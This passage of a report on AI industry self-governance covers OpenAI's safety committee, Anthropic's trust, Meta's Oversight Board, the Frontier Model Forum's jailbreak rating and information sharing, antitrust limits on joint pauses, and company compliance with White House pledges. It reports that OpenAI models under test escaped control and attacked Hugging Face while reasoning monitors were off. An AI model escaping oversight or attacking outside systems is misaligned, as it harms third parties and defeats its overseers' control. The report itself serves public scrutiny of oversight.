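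Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that signs of trouble had appeared well before the attack. According to a chronology that Not For Private Gain compiled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, OpenAI's security response staff traced suspicious activity to the tests in late June but advised that there was no need to stop them. In early July the models' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed the tests three days later.

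An even earlier opportunity had come months before the attack, when two employees emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, the New York Times reported in September. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the opening of the Times report, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

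Staff described OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, as making most of the daily security decisions, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation. Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for raising concerns and has slowed some of its research while it improves its testing. Five people told Reuters that staff had worried about OpenAI's security practices since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

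The committee had the authority to demand proper monitoring before the tests continued, because its remit covers the development of models as well as their release. But it would have had to know about the problem, and the two employees had written to executives. Kolter receives the same information as the company's directors, but executives largely decide what the directors receive. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the emails or the earlier breakouts.

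The committee may have known about the warning signs and let the tests go on. If so, it made a serious misjudgment, and OpenAI needs different members or stricter rules for them to apply. Or nobody may have told the committee, in which case it had the strongest veto in the industry but lacked the information to use it. The remedy would then be a direct line from employees to the committee, along with staff who could look for problems themselves. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the known warnings all stopped with executives or technical teams, but the evidence is thin.

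The committee's role after the attack is better documented. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, and said elsewhere that it was regularly briefing the members on new controls. OpenAI published a technical report in late August. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's report, says that Kolter had made no public comment by early September and that OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for his view. The article also describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra, which had come out the week before. The committee therefore presumably approved a major new model less than two months after the attack became public. A lawsuit over the incident may eventually reveal more.

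The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for it full time. The nonprofit is partly responsible for this, because the California memorandum requires the company to lend it staff and resources free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides how much is reasonable if the two disagree. Meanwhile, the company has been rearranging the teams the committee depends on for information. In August it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. In October it dismissed three safety researchers.

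The situation shows some signs of improvement. On September 9 Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI under human control, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment also satisfies the requirement for another independent director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

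Later that month OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Holding back a finished model is a real sacrifice, but OpenAI presented the decision as its own, so it is unclear whether the committee insisted on it, agreed with it or only heard about it.

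### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust can elect directors but has no power over releases. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the arrangement shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. The trust owns one special share, called class T, which entitles it to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Common shareholders elect two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred shares elect one. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither management nor the investors appoint them.

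A majority of the board gives the trust a great deal of power, if the trust uses it. In October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and under Anthropic's rules the chief executive breaks a tie. Directors rarely vote in blocs like this, but on paper the trust had lost its majority by leaving the seat empty. Its three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. All three know how to run large companies, but none made his name in AI safety.

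Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires the trust's agreement to convert the special share into an ordinary one. The override is therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published, so outsiders do not know how easily shareholders could use it.

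The listing would shift this balance toward the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, is dated October 26. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under the proposed structure, the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while the trust would still elect most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust would run Anthropic only once enough founders had left. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

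Investors who wanted Anthropic to cut corners would find it very hard to take over the board, and few listed companies have comparable protection. The trust is a much weaker check on the founders. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. According to Just Security, its chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The trust elects directors but has no vote on such decisions. It could replace directors afterwards, but the founders and their staff could apparently overrule it if they disagreed, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how readily staff may side with a chief executive.

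### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews content decisions rather than AI models, but it shows what a company is willing to make binding. Its rulings on single pieces of content bind Meta. In one recent case, the board overturned Meta's decision to take down a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, and Meta complied. The board's policy recommendations are only advice, but one of its committees tracks what Meta does with each one and publishes the results, so the public can see when Meta ignores them.

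The division between binding rulings and advice makes sense from Meta's point of view. Restoring one video costs almost nothing, whereas a new rule for billions of posts may be expensive or damage political goodwill. When Meta retreated from much of its content moderation, the founding member who wrote the Just Security article could denounce the decision but not overturn it. Releasing an AI model is more like setting a policy than ruling on a single post, since it affects every user and a year's revenue may depend on it. An AI company that copied Meta's arrangement could easily end up with a board that issues binding rulings on individual chatbot answers but can only advise on whether to launch the chatbot.

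The board has become more independent in how it recruits. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board, which now has 21, recruits new ones itself. The article recommends that AI companies set up outside bodies with binding powers, which would select their own members, draw on an industry-wide fund and act before harm occurs. No large AI developer has a body quite like this.

### The five questions for each body

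| Body | Who appoints it? | What may it see? | What can it stop? | Who hears its findings? | What follows if the company ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's councils | Management | Unreleased models and internal tests | Nothing that executives insist on | Management | Nothing outside the company |
| Microsoft's Aether Committee | Management | Internal plans and proposed sales | Nothing by itself | Senior leaders | Nothing outside the company |
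| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | What the company's directors see, through its chair | The release of any model | The nonprofit's board; the public hears very little | The nonprofit can enforce its contract or replace directors, and two attorneys general can sue |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Unclear, since the trust agreement is secret | No single decision | Mainly the directors | It can replace most directors, unless founders and employees overrule it |
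| Meta's Oversight Board | Its own members | The cases before it | Meta's decision on a single post | The public | Meta has agreed to obey rulings; ignoring advice brings only criticism |

Of these bodies, OpenAI's committee has the strongest power to stop a company's actions, and Meta's board shares its findings most widely. OpenAI could combine these strengths with little difficulty by disclosing when the committee delays a model and why, leaving out confidential details. The agreements already require the company to publish an annual report on its progress toward its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked that the report include this information.

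The campaign also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive the company's own stock market listing, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner. After the listing, delaying a model would also cost public shareholders money, and the directors would have to keep disregarding that whenever they voted on safety. The attorneys general would get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agreed to give up control.

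## Consortia: the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

A veto inside one company does not bind its rivals. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds back a model, Google and Anthropic can keep releasing theirs, and OpenAI may lose customers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading developers in July 2026 increasingly believed that progress might soon have to slow down, but that none of them could risk going first. An industry consortium seems like a natural response because it brings the rivals into one organisation.

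Consortia do several things well. Members can agree on common practices, so a safety test at one company means roughly the same thing at another. They can pool money for research that all of them need and none has much reason to pay for alone. They can also warn each other about attacks. A trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, so a company that hears about it early can fix the problem before attackers try it.

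Consortia usually cannot punish a member, because they depend on their members' fees and cooperation, and a company that dislikes the rules can leave. If a consortium expelled a large developer, it would lose money and much of its claim to represent the industry. A company can therefore join, benefit from the consortium's good reputation and contribute little, a common problem in other industries' trade associations.

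### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 and supplied its initial funding. Its purpose was very broad. In its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020), the founding director described making AI "fair, safe, just, and inclusive" as a critical responsibility. The partnership tried to include the industry's critics as members. By late 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them nonprofits, civic bodies or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union belonged to it, as did some of the companies they campaigned against.

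The Partnership publishes guidance and policy papers, which its members are free to ignore. It opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial and asked governments to create special visas for AI researchers. It named its members but rarely disclosed which had contributed to a given paper, so readers usually could not tell whether a recommendation came from a company or from its critics.

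Face recognition was a much harder subject for the Partnership. Amazon and Microsoft were well-known vendors of the technology, while several of the civil liberties groups wanted to ban it. The Partnership produced an educational guide and took no position on whether anyone should use face recognition.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. Its *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* had called ethical principles a first step and said that new binding safeguards had to follow. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership had not changed its corporate members' attitude or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on face recognition for mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

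The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that some corporate members had already made "incremental choices" because of their involvement. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection competition that the Partnership oversaw. She declined to name the companies involved in its work on fairness and transparency.

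Her plea for patience was reasonable for such a young organisation, but the evidence she offered was weak. A company that sells software has little to lose by joining a deepfake competition. Amazon and Microsoft made a real concession in June 2020 when they temporarily stopped selling face recognition to the police, but they did so during the largest protests in American history, not at the request of a consortium they helped to fund. An organisation that needs the ACLU and Amazon to agree will probably be least useful on questions where they strongly disagree.

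The Partnership achieved more in 2023, on a subject where its members agreed more. It published practices for AI-generated media, covering matters such as consent and labelling, and OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC were among those that endorsed them. Supporters also agreed to write up how they applied the practices to real cases, which outsiders can read, although each company chooses the case.

### The Frontier Model Forum's members and money

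Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took a narrower approach when they founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Only developers can join, and the Forum concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had the same six members in May 2026. They did not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

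A company must meet several conditions to get in, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out:

- It can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least a year.
- It publicly acknowledges that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publishes guidelines for managing them.
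- It has a process for assessing safety that "may lead to" the delay or suspension of a model.
- It supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
- It commits to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its work for at least three years.

These conditions are sensible, but they mostly test whether a company has a process, not whether the process has ever stopped anything. They also apply only to admission, with no procedure for removing a company that stops meeting them. Anthropic was still a member three months after it weakened its safety policy in February 2026, though it may well have met every condition throughout.

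Each member company has one representative on the Frontier Model Forum's board. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), at least four of the six directors work on policy or external affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in such jobs can commit a company to a joint document more easily than to delaying a launch.

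Members' fees fund the Forum, which has a small budget. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members contributed equally, each would have paid about $500,000 in 2025, perhaps the cost of one experienced AI researcher.

The AI Safety Fund is separate and somewhat larger, at about $12 million. Its money came from the four founding companies and from philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded research on AI risk. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on monitoring AI agents for deception, testing whether models help with biological attacks, and comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI.

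Some of this research has been useful well beyond the companies that paid for it. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. A single developer could have paid for the test, but its rivals might then have been slower to adopt it.

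The fund has become less independent, though. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, first administered it independently, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum's directors all work for AI companies, and the research the fund supports may embarrass those companies. There is no sign that this has affected any grant, but an independent administrator would be easy to justify and fairly cheap.

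### Common practices

The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces written guidance. By the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as how to test for dangerous capabilities and when to call in outside assessors. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. The tentative wording is accurate, since nobody has settled how to do this work, but it also makes it hard to accuse a member of falling short.

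In November 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) that could help hackers. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the method to CVSS, which security teams use to score flaws in ordinary software. Executives from every member except Meta endorsed the method in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The Forum does not yet know whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and is taking public comments until December 21.

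A shared scale can help even without penalties, because companies with limited staff want to know which problem to fix first. However, each member still decides how high a score it will tolerate in a model it already sells.

### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share warnings about frontier AI. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the terms with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also tried the idea on a small scale, by alerting researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's reports on misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* and later documents describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

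1. A member learns something that falls into one of three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or tampering with its training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.
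2. The member checks that the information concerns a serious risk to national security or public safety. The agreement does not cover ordinary product faults.
3. The member decides whether to share it. Sharing is voluntary, so a company that keeps a discovery to itself breaks no promise.
4. The information goes to other members through confidential channels that the Forum designed to protect trade secrets and to keep the companies within antitrust law.
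5. Recipients may use it only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, threat detection and model evaluations. Using a rival's discovery to build a more capable product is not among them.

The fact that sharing is voluntary matters most for capabilities of concern. A jailbreak may affect every member, so a company loses little by warning the others and may get a warning in return. But a company that tells its rivals what an unreleased model can do also reveals how far ahead it is.

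In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" information under the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the material to develop guidance and test data on prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and planned to try sharing with developers outside the Forum. Three months later the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete improvements across the member firms, but did not describe any.

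Outsiders can check that the agreement exists, which companies signed it and what it covers, but not how often the companies share information. The Forum has published no totals or examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether the six companies are in daily contact or have exchanged only a few files. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish the number of warnings in each category and how quickly recipients acted on them.

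### Cooperation against copying

The best-documented use of the Forum so far concerns a threat to its members' revenue. In distillation, developers train a small, cheap model on the answers of a larger one, and companies routinely do this with their own models. American developers call it adversarial distillation when a company uses a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude.

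In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American rivals were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy models. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) cited an official US estimate that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

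There is a real safety argument for this work, because a copied model can have most of the original's abilities without the safeguards against misuse, and the company that built the original cannot do anything about it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have a very large commercial interest in preventing copying, and would have had good reason to cooperate even if none of them cared about safety.

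The episode therefore shows that the Forum's channels can work, but it provides little evidence of what happens when a warning would harm the sender's own interests. Rivals cooperate most readily against a common enemy, and exchanging jailbreaks that threaten all of them is not much harder. It would be far more impressive if a company told its competitors about an embarrassing failure of its own, or about a dangerous ability that had just given it a lead. Some members may have done so in private, but the Forum has not published a case.

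Even in the effort against copying, the companies were unsure how much information antitrust law allowed them to share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce that law, said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break it. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that this assurance does not cover information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Data about who is using a model, and how heavily, could do both. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a government-led centre for sharing information about AI threats, but in February 2026 a senior cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for setting it up.

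### Why sharing does not inform the public

Sharing a warning with five competitors is quite different from telling a regulator or the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
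| When it happens | Continuously, before anything has gone wrong | After an event that meets a set definition | While the incident is under way |
| Who is involved | Developers, and sometimes researchers and governments | A company notifies a public authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities oversee safety | To contain the damage and recover |
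| Usual basis | Voluntary | A legal duty | The company's own plans |

The Forum argues that sharing information with peers should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. It also wants a precise definition of a reportable incident, written with input from the companies that would have to report, and it wants them to have enough time for a proper analysis. It thinks near misses and early warning signs should mostly be shared through voluntary channels.

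Much of this is sensible, because an authority that received thousands of trivial reports would struggle to find the serious ones. But the proposal would leave regulators dependent on the companies to tell them about the events that come before a disaster. Under the Forum's scheme, the trouble that OpenAI's staff noticed in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public would probably have counted as an early warning sign, which OpenAI could have shared with other members or kept to itself. Hugging Face is not a member, so it could not have expected a warning even if OpenAI had shared the information with the Forum.

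When it launched in 2023, the Forum said it would build ways of sharing information among companies, governments and others with a stake in AI safety. Nearly three years later, it was still only exploring how to share with governments. Competitors may be the easiest group to start with, since they have information to offer in return, but this leaves out the people most exposed to an accident.

### The antitrust limit on slowing down

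The question that worries many developers most is whether they could all slow down together, and this is where antitrust law constrains consortia most tightly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", which means courts will not consider any justification.

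In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that a coordinated pause closely resembles such an agreement, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products. He applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume once they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit.

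| Form of the pause | Antitrust risk | Practical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, since one company's failed test still holds back another's product | All the important developers have to hire the auditor |
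| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High, possibly illegal per se | Lawyers may advise against signing |

Features such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but they are also strong evidence of an agreement between competitors. A vague understanding carries less legal risk but is much less likely to hold.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law either. In the 1970s an American engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, which fall largely on people who are not customers, but a company would have to go through years of litigation to find out.

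The risk became concrete on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down. He suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

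On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

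The plaintiffs do not say that the dangers are invented. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they accept that any company may slow down on its own, and do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer thinks AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The suit may fail, since several executives can praise the same essay without having made an agreement. But the companies' lawyers can now cite an actual complaint the next time someone proposes a joint pause.

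The government could reduce the uncertainty. In February the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. In its submission the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued that the agencies should ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Joint safety research and shared standards would pass that test much more easily than an agreement to slow AI development, which would restrict output on purpose.

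A statute would solve the problem more cleanly. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a given danger threshold, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other. Felstead considers this the best solution but the least likely in the near term. Until such a law exists, companies may be unable to slow down jointly without legal risk, which would weaken the argument they often make that voluntary arrangements are faster and more flexible than legislation.

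However, antitrust law does not excuse every failure to cooperate. It allows joint funding of research, and it is unlikely to prevent one company from telling another about a jailbreak. The companies also accepted some legal risk when enough money was at stake, sharing information about Chinese copying while they were still unsure of the legal limits.

### The five questions

Only the Forum's members appoint its directors. In 2023 the Forum promised in *Our purpose* to set up an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy. It still expected advice from leaders in academia and civil society in the 2024 version of *Our mission*, but by September 2026 it had removed the advisory board from that page. The Partnership did include outsiders as members, although Access Now's departure suggests that membership alone gave them little influence over companies.

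Both organisations see only what their members choose to share. The Forum probably has access to more sensitive material than any advisory council has had, because its members trust its confidentiality and expect something in return. Neither can stop a release. The Partnership publishes its findings in papers that companies can ignore, while the Forum's most important information goes to other developers, who have no duty to pass it on.

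A company loses very little by ignoring either organisation. Forum members score better than other developers on keeping their promises to governments, but careful companies may be more likely to join. Stan reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which already run the Forum with three other companies, were planning a separate standards authority. This suggests that they did not see the Forum as the place to discipline companies.

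## Pledges to governments and how far companies kept them

Members of the Frontier Model Forum make promises mostly to one another. Since 2023, large AI developers have also made pledges to governments, usually at a summit or a White House ceremony. These pledges include no penalties for breaking them, but a government can at least propose a law if companies fall short. The pledges are also public, so anyone can compare them with what the companies did afterward.

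### The eight commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments meant to ensure that their AI products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

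In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored all 16 companies on evidence the companies had published. For each of the eight commitments, the table lists the number of yes-or-no indicators derived from it and the companies' average score.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
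| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | To work toward telling other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | To protect the files that hold a trained model, including from their own employees | 3 | 17% or 23% |
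| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | To help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish their models' capabilities, limitations, proper uses and safety test results | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To advance safety and privacy, protect children and empower trust and safety teams | 4 | 55% |
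| Society's greatest challenges | To support AI research on problems such as cancer and climate change, and education about AI | 3 | 35% |

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could have released one model after another without triggering any of the promises. In September the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best one.

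The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments, and Congress has not passed a law to replace them.

### From promises to scores

It is hard to check whether a company has kept a promise to "protect children" when nobody has defined what would count. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from a passage of the original text. Thirty indicators for each of 16 companies meant 480 judgements, which they made as follows:

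1. They collected what each company had published about its own conduct by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety policies. An AI search tool helped them find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports.
2. Two of the four authors scored every indicator independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed in 363 cases, or 76 percent.
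3. All four discussed the remaining 117 cases and settled on a score.
4. A company's overall score was the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, or four of 30 indicators, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least 15 months.

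The commitment on model weights shows how the scoring worked. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so this is among the most important of the eight promises. Anthropic's score on it came from three judgements:

- Does the company have security practices for protecting weights? Yes. Anthropic had described several, including controls that require two people to act together.
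- Does it have a programme for detecting threats from insiders? Yes. Anthropic's safety policy indicated that one existed, and no other developer had published as much.
- Does it limit access to the weights to employees who need it? No. The policy discussed tools for managing access, but did not specifically say that Anthropic used them to restrict access to weights.

Anthropic satisfied two of the three indicators, for a score of 67 percent. OpenAI and Microsoft got the same score with a different pair of indicators, showing evidence of restricted access but not of an insider programme. Google and Amazon satisfied one indicator each, and every other developer scored zero.

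Wang and colleagues give the average score for the weight security commitment as 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their detailed results. The whole difference seems to come from Palantir, which does not develop frontier models and gets full marks by default in the detailed tables. Scoring it zero instead brings the average down to 17 percent. With either figure, companies did worse on this commitment than on any other.

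The same kind of default inflates the watermarking score, because companies whose models do not produce sound or images got full marks for labelling them. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a promise, not that the company broke it. Anthropic, for example, probably had undisclosed rules on which employees could copy its most valuable files. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof of what they did, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them.

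Some zeros are stronger evidence of a broken pledge than others, though. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on third-party reporting, and most of those eight had probably not done what they promised. Secrecy is a poor explanation for their scores, because a company that offers rewards for reporting flaws needs outsiders to know about the offer.

A point also does not prove that a company behaved well. All the evidence came from the companies, and the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company acted against them elsewhere. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

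The researchers rejected some of the companies' claims about their own compliance. Meta said it had kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave it points only for public reporting, not for sharing. Salesforce cited the rewards it offered for reporting software flaws, but had not said whether they covered its AI systems.

Companies did well where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have advertised anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing confidential information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

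The study also cannot show how much the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, was already red-teaming its models before July 2023 and would surely have continued without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, saying what they did to keep each promise and what they would have done anyway. Anthropic has come closest, with a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions.

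### Why members of the Forum came top

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum may deserve some of the credit, since it writes technical reports partly to help members carry out voluntary commitments. But other explanations fit the numbers at least as well.

A small part of the gap comes from the scoring. The researchers accepted Forum membership as evidence of sharing, so it earned companies points on two of the information-sharing indicators. Without those two indicators, the gap falls from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

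Selection probably explains much more. The Forum admits only companies that already do some of what the researchers measured. Forum members are also among the richest AI developers, with plenty of staff to write documentation, and they build the kind of models the White House had in mind. Palantir and Salesforce had signed much the same text, although parts of it made little sense for their businesses.

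All six Forum members were also among the first seven signatories, so nobody can separate the effect of joining the Forum from whatever made these companies sign early. The seventh signatory, Inflection, scored only 37 percent, but Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024, so Inflection was hardly comparable to the others by the end of that year. Scores for Amazon and Meta from before and after they joined in May 2024 would be much better evidence, but the study scored each company only once.

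### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

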